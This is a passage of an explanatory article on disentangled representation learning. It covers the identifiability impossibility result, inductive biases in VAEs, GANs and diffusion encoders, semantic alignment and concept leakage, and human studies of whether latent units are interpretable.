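Only step 3 mixes the factors, since the other steps treat each one separately. The values still follow independent bell curves after the rotation, so step 4 restores the original distribution. Suppose the size is 0.9 and the brightness is 0.5, with both factors spread evenly between 0 and 1. These correspond to bell-curve values of 1.28 and 0, which a 45-degree rotation turns into 0.91 and −0.91, and the last step turns those into 0.82 and 0.18. If the size then falls to 0.5 while the brightness stays the same, both new units move to 0.5. Infinitely many matrices would work in step 3, so there are infinitely many such mixtures.

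Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that research on *independent component analysis* (ICA), which recovers independent signals from mixtures, produced a similar result in 1999. They add an explicit construction of an alternative in which every unit depends on every factor.

The theorem covers continuous factors, but the same problem arises with discrete ones. Suppose two factors are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no. One unit could record the first factor, and another could record whether the two factors agree. These units are also independent and equally likely to take either value, yet the second depends on both factors. Results on recovering quantized (coarsely divided) factors rely on extra assumptions about how the factors are distributed.

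### What follows for interpretation

Even if a training method that uses only images happens to return a code whose units match the true factors, the same images could have come from a world in which mixtures of those factors were the true factors. The same code would then be entangled. The two cases can't be distinguished from the images alone. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this problem remains even with infinite data.

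A good fit to the data is therefore no evidence that a unit means what it seems to mean. A code that mixes the underlying factors can achieve the same reconstruction error and likelihood, and its generator can produce equally realistic pictures. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) had already noted in *InfoGAN* that it is easy to construct perfect generative models with arbitrarily bad representations.

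The evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as labels or a person who varies the unit and looks at the pictures. Anyone who varied $u_1$ would see size and brightness change together. The theorem doesn't undermine that kind of check. It also doesn't imply that every method fails in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. A method needs an *inductive bias*, a preference built into the model or its training for one of the many solutions that fit. Locatello and colleagues stress that the bias also has to suit the dataset, since otherwise it will reliably select the wrong solution.

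### The study of 12,000 models

In the same paper, Locatello and colleagues tested whether the methods of the time had such biases. They trained six variants of the VAE on seven datasets, using six penalty strengths for each variant and 50 random seeds for each combination. The seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. All 12,600 models had the same network design and ten units. Repeating the work would take one graphics processor about two and a half years.

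The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores, averaged over metrics and datasets. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A poor setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one, and no method was consistently the best.

This matters more because good runs are hard to recognise without labels. Locatello and colleagues tried reconstruction error, divergence from the prior, the training objective and the estimated dependence between units, but none consistently tracked the disentanglement scores. They also tried choosing settings on one dataset and reusing them elsewhere. When only the seed changed, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7 per cent of trials. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different dataset, and to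 54.9 per cent, little better than chance, when the disentanglement score was also different.

To read a unit's value, researchers normally use the mean that a VAE's encoder outputs for that unit, not a random draw. Stronger penalties made randomly drawn codes less correlated across units, as intended, but generally made the means *more* correlated. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations between the means directly.

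These findings date from 2018 and concern only VAEs. Some later systems vary much less between seeds. Yang and colleagues ran each method fifteen times on Shapes3D, and the standard deviation of the disentanglement score was 0.03 for EncDiff, against 0.114 for β-TCVAE, one of the six older methods. Choosing settings without labels is still a problem. Yang and colleagues chose EncDiff's noise schedule by comparing the disentanglement scores of four candidates on Shapes3D, and computing those scores requires labels.

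### Biases in variational autoencoders

The β-VAE multiplies the second term of the VAE objective by a number β greater than 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The preference for unmixed units comes from a shortcut in the implementation: the encoder gives each unit its own spread but cannot represent correlations between the errors in different units. Without this restriction, the units could be mixed freely, because the prior *p(z)* is a bell curve with no preferred axes, and Rolínek and colleagues prove that rotating the code leaves the idealised objective unchanged. Researchers probably adopted the restriction to save computation, which is why the title of Rolínek and colleagues' paper includes "by accident".

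A simplified calculation shows how the restriction favours particular axes. Suppose that one step in size changes the picture ten times as much as one step in brightness, and that the two changes run in perpendicular directions in the space of pixels. Training adds noise to each unit and penalises narrow noise by roughly minus the logarithm of its width. In the unmixed code, the size unit might need noise of width 0.01, while noise of width 0.1 in the brightness unit distorts the picture equally. The total penalty is 4.61 + 2.30 = 6.91. After a 45-degree rotation, a step in either unit changes the picture 7.1 times as much as a step in brightness alone, so both units need a width of about 0.014, and the total penalty rises to 8.53. Training therefore favours the unmixed code, and β multiplies the difference.

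If both factors changed the image equally, the two penalties would be equal and the tie would remain. Much like principal component analysis, the β-VAE therefore sorts factors by how much they affect the pixels, regardless of whether they mean anything to a person.

Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, derives the conditions a generator must meet for its units to control statistically independent parts of the data. Changing one unit must move the image in a direction perpendicular to the changes made by the others, and the size of that move must not depend on the other units' values. Under these conditions, the data determine the factors up to order and sign. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the conditions exclude most generators. VAE training encourages both conditions only on average, and the second only approximately. Ordinary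 pictures may also violate them. In Shapes3D, for example, object colour and size do not meet the second condition, because repainting a large object changes more pixels than repainting a small one.

A high β also has a cost. Kim and Mnih split the average penalty into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\big[D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + D_{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first part is the information that the code holds about the image, and *q(z)* in the second is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. Raising β penalises both, so the reconstructions get worse and some factors may disappear from the code. Kim and Mnih's *FactorVAE* leaves β at 1 and subtracts a separate term instead:

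$$\gamma\, D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

The divergence in this term is the *total correlation*, which is zero only when the units are independent. To estimate it, Kim and Mnih take a batch of codes and shuffle each unit's values separately across the images, which removes any dependence between units. They then train a discriminator to distinguish shuffled codes from original ones and compute the estimate from the probabilities it assigns.

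Chen and colleagues, who devised the mutual information gap, also penalise the total correlation in their *β-TCVAE*, but they estimate it with a formula that needs no extra network. They divide the β-VAE's penalty into three terms: the units' information about the image, the total correlation, and each unit's departure from the prior. They give extra weight only to the total correlation. Removing the information term made no significant difference.

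Total correlation also cannot distinguish the rotated units from the original ones. The rotated units $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent, so their total correlation is zero, as it is for size and brightness. Kim and Mnih warn that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement, and give the example of a code that carries no information about the image. The rotated code is harder to detect because it carries all the information, so checking reconstruction would not expose it. Whatever favors the right axes must come from another part of the model, most likely the encoder's separate spreads. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on Shapes3D, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE had almost the same average disentanglement, 0.611 and 0.613.

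### InfoGAN and EncDiff

A plain GAN's generator is free to ignore any unit. Chen, Duan and colleagues therefore split its input into noise *z* and a code *c*, and added a network *Q* that tries to guess the code from the generated image:

$$\min_{G,Q}\max_D\; V(D,G) - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c|x)\big] + H(c)\Big)$$

*V* is the usual objective over which the generator and discriminator compete, and *H(c)* is the entropy of the code. The expression in the large brackets is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and image, so raising it raises the minimum information they must share. On handwritten digits with a ten-valued unit, the bound quickly reached its maximum of 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten. Once someone had matched each of the unit's values to a digit, the unit classified digits with 5 per cent error.

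Like total correlation, mutual information doesn't select axes, because a reversible mixture of continuous units carries the same information as the original units. For the digits, some of the bias came from how the code was set up. Chen, Duan and colleagues chose one unit with ten possible values and two continuous units, and a ten-valued unit suits a digit's identity much better than its slant. This choice relied on prior knowledge about the dataset, even though the images had no labels.

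EncDiff adds no penalty for dependence. Its encoder and diffusion network train together on the ordinary task of predicting noise,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,S)-\epsilon\big\|$$

where *S* is the set of vectors made from the units. Yang and colleagues attribute its success to two biases. Diffusion limits how much information passes at each step, and the limit loosens as the noise falls, which they compare to a VAE variant whose capacity grows during training. Cross-attention then ties units to regions of the picture, much as it ties words to regions in text-to-image models.

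They tested both on Shapes3D, where the full system scored 0.969 for disentanglement. The score fell to 0.637 when the code rescaled the network's features as a whole instead of entering through cross-attention, and to 0.178 when cross-attention was kept but an ordinary decoder replaced diffusion. The design clearly matters, but the proposed explanation is incomplete. Attention to regions could explain how EncDiff separates wall colour from floor colour, but not how it separates an object's colour from its shape, since both occupy the same region. The version without diffusion also had a different loss and lacked part of the original network, so diffusion may not account for the whole drop. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that complex data remain difficult. Even on two other standard benchmarks the scores were lower, at 0.685 on MPI3D and 0.279 on Cars3D, though Cars3D has no labels for some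 factors, such as colour.

### What weak labels and paired images add

A small amount of outside information can settle the choice of units more directly. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) considers pairs of images that differ in at least one factor but share most of them, with no record of which factors changed or how many. Under weak further assumptions, such pairs determine the factors.

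If two pictures differ only in the size of the object, one unit changes between them in the unmixed code, but both units change in the rotated code. A method that favours codes in which few units change will therefore select the unmixed one. The pairs of pictures must be varied enough, because two factors that always change together would still look like one. Neighbouring video frames are a natural source of pairs, since little changes from one frame to the next.

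*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses three other kinds of supervision: labels for only some of the factors, pairs known to match in a given factor, and pairs ranked by a factor, such as which of two objects is larger. It sets out when each guarantees disentanglement and when it does not. For interpreting the units, all three have an advantage over unannotated pairs, because the annotator has already named the factor that the resulting unit is supposed to represent.

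### Compositional bias

Penalties and network designs usually suit one type of factor. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (Jung, Lee and Hong, 2025) instead puts the bias into a rule for mixing codes, which can be swapped without changing the rest of the system. The encoder turns two images into units, the rule combines these into a new code, and the decoder generates a picture from that code. One loss trains the system to make the picture realistic, as measured by a separately trained diffusion model. Another encodes the picture again and trains the system to bring the result closer to the mixed code than to the codes of other images.

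For attributes such as colour, each unit comes from one image or the other, never both, because an object has only one colour. For whole objects, the rule may take any units from either image, because a scene can contain any combination of objects. Jung and colleagues tested the parts of the system on Shapes3D:

| Losses in addition to reconstruction | Mixing rule | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
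| None | None | 0.175 |
| Realism | Attributes | 0.224 |
| Consistency with the mixed code | Attributes | 0.597 |
| Both | Attributes | 0.887 |
| Both | Objects | 0.127 |

The last two rows show the effect of an inductive bias, since the images and losses are the same and only the rule differs. The rule also made it possible to separate objects and artistic style in the same scenes. When Jung and colleagues exchanged the style unit between two images, the new picture had the intended style in 96.5 per cent of cases, against at most 12.2 per cent for the other methods they tried. In their main comparison on Shapes3D, the system averaged 0.837. EncDiff, which was not in that comparison, scored higher on Shapes3D and MPI3D but lower on Cars3D.

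In principle, the rotated code passes both tests. Its units are independent, so swapping them between images gives another ordinary code and a realistic picture, and an accurate encoder would recover that code. The mixing rule evidently works together with other inductive biases in the networks, and nobody has yet proved that the rule determines the factors.

### Disentanglement without a generator

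All these methods train a generator along with the code, but many widely used image encoders have no generator. Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, defines disentanglement using only the probability density of the data and a *metric*, a rule for measuring distances between nearby images. An encoder can supply the metric if the distance between two nearby images is taken to be the distance between its outputs for them.

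At a chosen image, the shortest paths leading away from it serve as local axes. The axes are *pointwise disentangled* if the second derivatives of the log density form a diagonal matrix, which means that the axes are independent to second order at that point. Cunningham shows that this matrix comes from

$$\mathcal{D} = \nabla^2\log\rho - \tfrac{1}{3}\,\mathrm{Ric}$$

where *ρ* is the density relative to the metric and Ric corrects for the curvature of the space. The right axes are those that make $\mathcal{D}$ diagonal. They are unique up to order and sign if the diagonal entries all differ.

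In a flat space the curvature term vanishes. Two independent Gaussian variables with variances 4 and 1 then give diagonal entries of −0.25 and −1. After a 45-degree rotation, both diagonal entries are −0.625 and the off-diagonal entries have magnitude 0.375, so the rotated axes fail the test. If both variances are 1, the matrix is diagonal under every rotation, and the test still cannot distinguish between the axes, as with size and brightness at the start. The metric is therefore the inductive bias here, because someone has to choose it and it sets the scale on which one factor varies more than another.

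Cunningham tested the method on simulated data from four kinds of space, with 32 to 36 hidden factors and two coordinate systems for each. It recovered the factors with a mean correlation coefficient of 1.00 every time, while a standard linear method ranged from 0.38 to 0.99. The simulation used the same geometry that the method assumes, and the method received the exact density, so the result confirms the mathematics but is weak evidence of how the method would perform on photographs. Applying it to a typical pretrained encoder would require a formula for the density of images and third derivatives of the network, which would take a prohibitive amount of computation. The axes are also local, meaning that a direction found at one face need not correspond to a direction found at another, so the method does not provide a unit that a person could name once and then read in every image.

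## When a person can understand a unit

A unit can respond to a single cause and still mean nothing to the person reading it. Whitney (2016), in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, imagines videos in which each pixel changes hue between frames by an amount that depends on the number of letters in the Arabic name of the object shown there. The most disentangled code for these videos would follow that rule exactly, but most people would find it easier to use a table of English names with a colour change beside each one. In Whitney's less contrived second example, the most independent axis for predicting stock prices might be a blend of public opinion, consumer confidence and guesses about interest rates. An analyst would find three separate units easier to understand, even if they described the market less well.

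Disentangled units often seem easy to interpret when the data are images. Whitney attributes this to people's skill at working out what causes what in a visible scene, which means their own concepts already resemble the factors. This resemblance is less reliable the further the data are from ordinary experience. Whitney considers a code interpretable if a person can predict how a change in the scene will change the code, and how a change in the code will change the scene.

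### Two observers and a set of knobs

Marconato and colleagues formalize this idea, starting from the premise that a representation is interpretable only to somebody. Learning an interpretable representation therefore means finding a map from images to units that lets a machine and a specific person communicate.

They then treat the person as a second observer. The factors produce an image, the encoder turns it into units, and the person turns the same image into concepts. Those concepts need not match the factors. For example, biological processes in the tree make an apple look ripe, but few people know what they are. People understand redness, even though it causes nothing in the apple. A colour-blind viewer may have no concept for a difference in wavelength that affects the image.

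The argument also assumes that names refer to the person's concepts. A name for a unit is useful only if it means the same thing there as it does to the person. Whether a unit is interpretable therefore depends on whether the person can apply a concept's name to it without changing what the name means.

Marconato and colleagues describe this transfer as a game. The person gets a set of knobs, each controlling one factor they understand, and a display of all the units. They turn the size knob and watch the display. If they can work out which unit goes with size, they label it "size" and move on to the next knob.

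Two conditions guarantee that the game succeeds. Together they define *alignment*, or semantic alignment: a match between units and concepts that is simple enough for the names to carry over. In the basic case, where the factors can change independently and the person understands them, each unit $M_j$ that is supposed to be interpretable must have the form

$$M_j = \mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)},\,N_j\big)$$

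where $G_{\pi(j)}$ is the one factor that goes with unit *j*, $N_j$ is random noise, and $\mu_j$ is the function that turns the factor into the unit's value.

- **No mixing.** As long as the unit's own factor stays fixed, forcing the other factors to change leaves the unit as it was. Marconato and colleagues prove that this is the same as disentanglement in the causal sense, where the post-interventional disagreement (PIDA) is zero.
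- **Monotonic relation.** As the factor increases, the unit's average value either always rises or always falls.

The second condition excludes a unit that never changes, which the first condition alone would allow. Two units may copy the same factor, since a person can trace both units back to it.

Alignment also reduces the number of labeled examples a person needs. With ten yes-or-no concepts, changing each unit once is enough to match every concept to its unit, so the person needs about ten examples. If the code scrambles the concepts in some reversible way, matching them may take as many as 2¹⁰, or 1,024, examples.

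### A size unit in the wrong order

To show that disentanglement is not enough, Marconato and colleagues point out that nothing in it prevents the function $\mu_j$ from shuffling the values of the factor. Object size in the Shapes3D dataset has eight steps, and a shuffled unit might encode them like this:

| Object size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the unit | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

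Suppose a unit depends only on an object's size and gives each of eight sizes its own value from 1 to 8, but in scrambled order. If no other unit carries size, this one is perfect by the FactorVAE score, the mutual information gap and the interventional robustness score. It is also perfect by the disentanglement score when a random forest makes the predictions, because decision trees can split the scale anywhere. A person who increases the size step by step sees the unit go from 5 to 2 to 7 and cannot guess the next value. Moving the unit steadily from 1 to 8 is just as confusing, since the object jumps through sizes 4, 2, 6, 8, 1, 7, 3 and 5.

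With eight sizes, a patient user could copy out the table and use it. No such table exists for a continuous scale, and the user would know from the name "size" which factor the unit carries but not how to read it.

Some measures do detect the problem. The correlation between size and the shuffled unit is only 0.10, so the mean correlation coefficient would be low. A linear predictor would fail too, so a high disentanglement score implies alignment if it comes from an accurate linear predictor. But a linear predictor also penalises units that follow their factor along a curve, which a person may read without trouble. Marconato and colleagues prefer to measure the two conditions separately. For the second, they suggest checking whether pairs of values that are further apart in the factor are also further apart in the unit. The shuffled unit fails this check, because its values for neighbouring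 sizes are 4.4 apart on average, while those for the smallest and largest objects are only 1 apart.

### Factors with no order, or with no end

The monotonic condition assumes that the factor's values have an order, but shapes have no natural order. Shapes3D numbers its four shapes arbitrarily, and a unit that takes a different value for each shape is monotonic under only two of the 24 possible numberings. Whether the unit counts as aligned would therefore depend on which numbering the dataset uses.

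Hue causes a different difficulty because it is circular. A single unit can be monotonic in hue only if its value jumps between two almost identical reds. The sine and cosine of the hue avoid that jump, but each rises over half the circle and falls over the other half, so neither is monotonic.

Marconato and colleagues handle such cases by grouping factors and units into *blocks*. Each block of units must depend on only one block of factors, but mixing within a block is allowed. Their examples are a category spread over several yes-or-no units, one for each value, and a position given in polar coordinates. The sine–cosine pair for hue would also fit. Nose shape and sky colour belong in separate blocks, because if they shared one, a change to either could alter the units that describe the other. In place of the monotonic relation, they require that the map from factors to units be reversible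 on average and *simulatable*, meaning that a person can anticipate what it does. A map that rotates and shifts the coordinates of a position and then rescales them should pass. A conformal map, which bends the plane while preserving angles, is reversible but may be too hard to follow.

This answers the objection but makes the definition less precise. Anyone can check from a table whether a relation is monotonic, whereas Marconato and colleagues say that what people can simulate depends on their knowledge and mental limits, and that user studies have to settle it. Even with the formal definition, then, we need experiments to tell whether a person can understand a unit for shape or hue.

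A person can test a unit by changing a factor and watching how the unit responds, but someone who edits an image changes the unit and watches the picture. The results can differ when one factor causes another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so it changes both the temperature unit and the colour unit. If the model has no link between these units, changing the temperature unit directly leaves the colour alone, which will mislead a user who expects hot metal to glow. For models whose units have causal relations of their own, Marconato and colleagues therefore add the stricter condition that changing a unit must have the same consequences as the corresponding change to the person's concept.

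### Information under the wrong name

Labels can assign shape to one unit and size to another during training, but they do not remove the need for a game, because a unit named after one concept can also carry information about another. This problem, called *concept leakage*, can happen even with complete labels for the named concepts.

Marconato and colleagues use dSprites, a dataset of small white shapes on a black background, to illustrate how a unit can encode more than its name suggests. They train an encoder with full labels for shape and size on images where every shape is centred, then keep the encoder fixed. In new images, the shapes appear near the top-right or bottom-left corner, and a classifier has to tell which corner from the shape and size units alone. It does better than chance, which would be impossible if those units encoded only shape and size. Position never varied in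 the training images, so the encoder was never trained to keep it out of the two units.

The amount of leakage is the advantage that the units give to the best possible predictor:

$$\Lambda = \max_{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Y\mid M)\big] - \max_{r}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log r(Y)\big]$$

Here *Y* is the answer (the corner), *M* the named units, *q* a predictor that uses them and *r* one that does not. If both corners are equally common, the second term is −0.69. A predictor that picks the right corner 80 per cent of the time, and gives its choice a probability of 0.8 each time, averages −0.50, so the leakage is 0.19 out of a maximum of 0.69. Marconato and colleagues prove that leakage is zero if the named units carry no information about the factors that determine the answer, and that aligned units meet this requirement.

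Checking a unit against its labels will not reveal whether it also encodes other factors. Suppose a unit should be near 1 for squares and near 0 for other shapes. It can be 0.95 for squares on the right and 0.85 for squares on the left, and every predicted label will still be correct. Some researchers attribute this to using a continuous number for a yes-or-no concept. Marconato and colleagues attribute it to the failure to keep other factors out of the unit. The two explanations are compatible, because a continuous number can hold extra information, which gets in when the factors are poorly separated.

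Most research on leakage concerns *concept bottleneck models*, which predict a list of named concepts from an image and compute their final answer from those concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms. A unit has inter-concept leakage if it holds more information about a second concept than the true label of its own concept does, and task leakage if it holds more information about the final answer than that label does. Only the surplus counts as leakage, so an accurate unit does not leak just because the concepts are correlated.

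Both quantities are hard to estimate when units are continuous or consist of many numbers. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for each form and uses them to find inter-concept leakage in a popular design that represents each concept as a vector. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found in synthetic tests that the stability of its measure depended on the classifier used to compute it.

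Espinosa Zarlenga also questions whether leakage makes a model less interpretable. Lists of concepts are rarely complete, so a model without leakage lacks information it needs. In one experiment, two models had to name bird species with only 22 labelled concepts. The first model used only those concepts. The second also had 500 unlabelled units, and its training penalised wrong answers it gave when all the concepts were set to their true values.

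| | 22 concepts only | 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled units |
|---|---|---|
| Species named correctly | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Quality of concept predictions (ROC-AUC) | 93.9% | 93.7% |

For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five units with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two copies of the first model with different random seeds (4.5). The second model therefore used the named concepts much as the first did. It also responded well when someone corrected those concepts.

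This is a good reply to the claim that any leakage ruins a model, but it applies less to the dSprites case. The extra information about birds could pass through 500 unnamed units, so the named units did not have to carry it. But if a unit labelled "size" reveals position, a person who reads it believes something false about what it contains.

### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

Definitions of alignment involve claims about people, and Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) devised a way to test such claims in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. Participants see two images from the same generator, their own and a target, along with a slider for each unit. Moving a slider immediately changes their image, and they try to reach a set level of agreement with the target, shown as a percentage. Someone who knows what each slider does should get there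 faster than someone who has to search.

Ross and colleagues used dSprites, Sinelines (artificial curves, each a straight line plus a wave) and MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits). On dSprites and Sinelines, participants had to reach 90 per cent agreement and could skip a task after trying for 30 seconds. On MNIST, the limits were 75 per cent and 45 seconds. For dSprites and Sinelines, they compared a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a "ground-truth" model whose five units were the real factors, and fifteen paid online workers per dataset tried all three. For MNIST, each model had its own group of fifteen. All the models in the table have five units.

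| Dataset | Model | Disentanglement score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 51% |
| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | 75% |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 63% |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 1.00 | 83% |
| MNIST | Autoencoder | – | 38% |
| MNIST | VAE | – | 40% |
| MNIST | InfoGAN | – | 51% |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE | – | 61% |
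| MNIST | Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | – | 72% |

On both artificial datasets, people did better with the models that scored higher for disentanglement. This is some of the best evidence that the scores are related to human understanding, although it covers only three models per dataset, two of which were extreme cases.

On MNIST, the semi-supervised model had learned from digit labels, and one of its controls selected the digit. All ten students in a separate think-aloud study said this helped a lot. The contrast between 72 and 38 per cent therefore reflects the value of one clearly meaningful control as much as the value of disentanglement in general. The β-TCVAE, which had no labels, is the fairer comparison, but its lead over the autoencoder is less certain because only fifteen people used each model and their results varied widely. The MNIST figures also leave out anyone who failed all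 seven tasks, which probably makes the worst models look better than they were.

People can finish these tasks without understanding the units. With the autoencoder, students stopped asking what the sliders meant and moved each one until the percentage stopped rising. One said this took so little thought that it left room for a conversation. Completion rates for poor models therefore partly measure persistence. Participants' own descriptions help to distinguish understanding from persistence. One participant in a pilot study named all five ground-truth units of dSprites during the first task. In the MNIST study, students could type a label next to each slider, a real version of the name-transfer game. Five students produced only four labels in total for the autoencoder's five units, and one of those was "791". For one unit of the semi-supervised model, nearly all the labels described rotation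 or skew. Another student, working with the β-TCVAE, understood what some sliders did but found that "there's not an agreed upon word for it".

Ross and colleagues also tried a simpler test with still pictures, but it did not distinguish the models. Participants saw an image and had to guess whether one hidden unit was low, medium or high. One version of the test showed them *traversals*, rows of images in which the unit rises from left to right. The other showed examples sorted into low, medium and high. With sorted examples from Sinelines, people were right 81 per cent of the time for the entangled autoencoder and only 65 per cent for the true factors.

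Participants could answer by finding the picture that looked most similar, without forming any idea of what the unit meant; one called this "blind trust". The autoencoder's examples at each level sometimes varied so little that matching was trivial. Some true factors, however, were almost impossible to judge from still images. A shape rotated by nearly a full turn looks the same as one that has hardly rotated, so participants couldn't tell "high" from "low", and their accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. The layout also affected accuracy. People struggled to judge horizontal position when the row of pictures also ran horizontally, but they judged vertical position almost perfectly.

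One pilot participant who had used both versions found the sorted examples easier, because traversals required them to "mentally create" the three categories. This is only one person's remark, but it identifies what traversals leave out. They show what a unit does through a row of gradually changing pictures, but not where one attribute ends and the next begins.

### Later studies with people

Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022), in *GANSlider*, gave the same kind of task to 138 people, using faces from StyleGAN2. They removed the percentage because Ross and colleagues had seen people follow it blindly. Participants used one to ten sliders. Each additional slider raised the number of actions by about 19 per cent and reduced the odds of a better interpretability rating by 34 per cent. Dang and colleagues recommend showing three to five sliders at once.

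The sliders followed the directions in which the model's codes varied most, in descending order. Tasks with ten sliders therefore included weaker directions, which may have been harder to interpret regardless of the number of sliders. Half of the tasks showed small preview images along each slider. These reduced the number of actions people took, but Dang and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy, speed or rated interpretability. When asked for improvements, 35 per cent of respondents wanted labels on the sliders.

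In *LatentGandr* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues tried to make the directions more meaningful by computing them separately for each neighbourhood of similar images. Fifteen students rebuilt pictures of wild animals with this system and with an interface like that of Dang and colleagues. They were about equally accurate with both, but LatentGandr took more time and more actions. The students found both systems somewhat opaque, especially when a slider changed several features at once or had no clear meaning, and some asked for labels. A label would help with a slider whose single meaning hasn't been pointed out, but it can do little for one that changes the ears and the fur together.

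Matching tests are still used for image features, and *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a weakness much like the one in the still-picture task. In an earlier test, participants saw images that activated a feature strongly and others that activated it weakly, then had to choose which of two new images belonged with the strong ones. In one trial, the weak images all suggested corn, so a participant could choose correctly by rejecting the picture of corn, without knowing what the feature detects. A control experiment replaces the strong images with uninformative ones. If the test measured only understanding, participants should then score 50 per cent.

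### One place and one simple change

Training might aim for the properties shared by units that people find easier to understand. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) propose two such properties in *Where and What?*. They hypothesize that a unit is usually interpretable if people can consistently say where in the image it acts, a property they call *spatial constriction*. For example, a unit for the fringe of someone's hair should change the upper part of the face and leave the background alone. They also hypothesize that an interpretable unit produces a change that looks simple, which they call *perceptual simplicity*.

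One GAN is designed to make each unit's effect both local and simple. For each unit, the generator learns a mask made of a few rectangles, and the unit can alter the picture only inside its mask. To encourage simple effects, the system changes one unit of a code at random and generates images from the old and new codes. A second network learns to recover both codes from the images. The loss allows less error in the changed unit than in the others, which pushes the generator to give each unit an effect that is easy to recognise.

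The second hypothesis offers a way to tell rotated units from unrotated ones when their statistics are the same. Zhu and colleagues took a code for Shapes3D with one unit for wall colour and one for floor colour, and rotated the axes. The units are equally independent in both versions, but a person can see that each rotated unit changes both colours. Zhu and colleagues moved along an axis in small steps and added up the differences between successive images, as measured by a network trained to recognise objects. The total reached a local minimum whenever the axes lined up with wall and floor colour. This would happen if the differences in wall and floor simply add, because a step of length 1 at 45 degrees changes each colour by 0.71, for a total of 1.41 rather than 1.

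Averaging these distances over many starting points and adding them up over the units gives a score that needs no labels. Zhu and colleagues applied it to 1,800 of the VAEs that Locatello and colleagues had trained on dSprites. Its rank correlation with the disentanglement score was 0.44 for all the models and 0.72 for those with more than four active units. The restriction matters because a model can get a good label-free score by ignoring some of the factors. However, a sensible cut-off is easier to choose when the number of factors is already known, as it is for dSprites, which has five.

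Spatial constriction is a weaker guide. Zhu and colleagues say that the hypothesis does not hold on dSprites, where shapes can appear anywhere, and adding the masks lowered the FactorVAE score there from 83.5 to 81.5 (out of 100). Location also cannot separate an object's colour from its shape. Perceptual simplicity depends on how one measures what people see. Zhu and colleagues' network gave a unit for colour saturation a very low score because the network responds mainly to objects and their parts. They evaluated their system with automatic scores and their own inspection of the images, so both hypotheses still lack a test like that of Ross and colleagues.

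### Interpretable to whom?

Zhu and colleagues assume that people perceive things similarly enough for one training method to serve everyone. They accept, however, that no method can determine without further information whether a user wants colour divided into red, green and blue or into hue, saturation and brightness. Marconato and colleagues go much further and call interpretability inherently subjective. Their example is the medical term "intraepithelial", which may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to the patient.

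For simple images, the evidence favours the milder view. Online workers and computer science students found the same MNIST models easy and hard, and students who worked separately chose similar labels for the same units. People seem to agree well enough about rotation and thickness. But digits, faces and animals are familiar to everybody, and none of these studies compared experts with laypeople. They were therefore unlikely to find the disagreement that Marconato and colleagues have in mind, which would be more likely with medical scans or financial data.

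Subjectivity also affects what labels can show about a unit. The annotators are usually not the people using the model, so even a unit that matches their labels perfectly represents their concepts, not necessarily the user's. This makes little difference for "Eyeglasses" in the CelebA face dataset, but a unit that matches "Attractive" reflects what one company's annotators found attractive. A user who reads the name in their own sense will misunderstand the unit.

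Marconato and colleagues accept imperfect agreement. People communicate successfully with words they understand slightly differently, and alignment has to hold only for the values that come up. If a model sorts apples by ripeness, its user needs to know what the colour unit does for red, but not for blue.

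## Attribute boundaries inside a unit

A unit that encodes only object colour is still hard to interpret if red and blue objects produce overlapping values, because a value in the overlap could come from either colour.

### Two curves on one scale

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attribute *a* when the unit has the value *z*:

$$P(a\mid z)=\frac{p(z\mid a)\,P(a)}{\sum_{a'}p(z\mid a')\,P(a')}$$

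Here *P(a)* is how common the attribute is, and *p(z|a)* is the distribution of the unit's values among images that have it. An *attribute boundary* is a value of the unit at which the most probable attribute changes. The boundary is ambiguous if the values for different attributes overlap around it, so that for many images no attribute is close to certain.

Suppose that half the objects are blue and half are red. The blue codes form a bell curve centred at −1, the red codes form one centred at +1, and both have standard deviation σ. The rule then simplifies to

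$$P(\text{red}\mid z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2z/\sigma^2}}$$

The boundary is at 0 whatever σ is, but the two curves overlap much more when σ is large.

| | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Codes on the wrong side of 0 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Chance of red at the value 0.2 | 60% | 83% |
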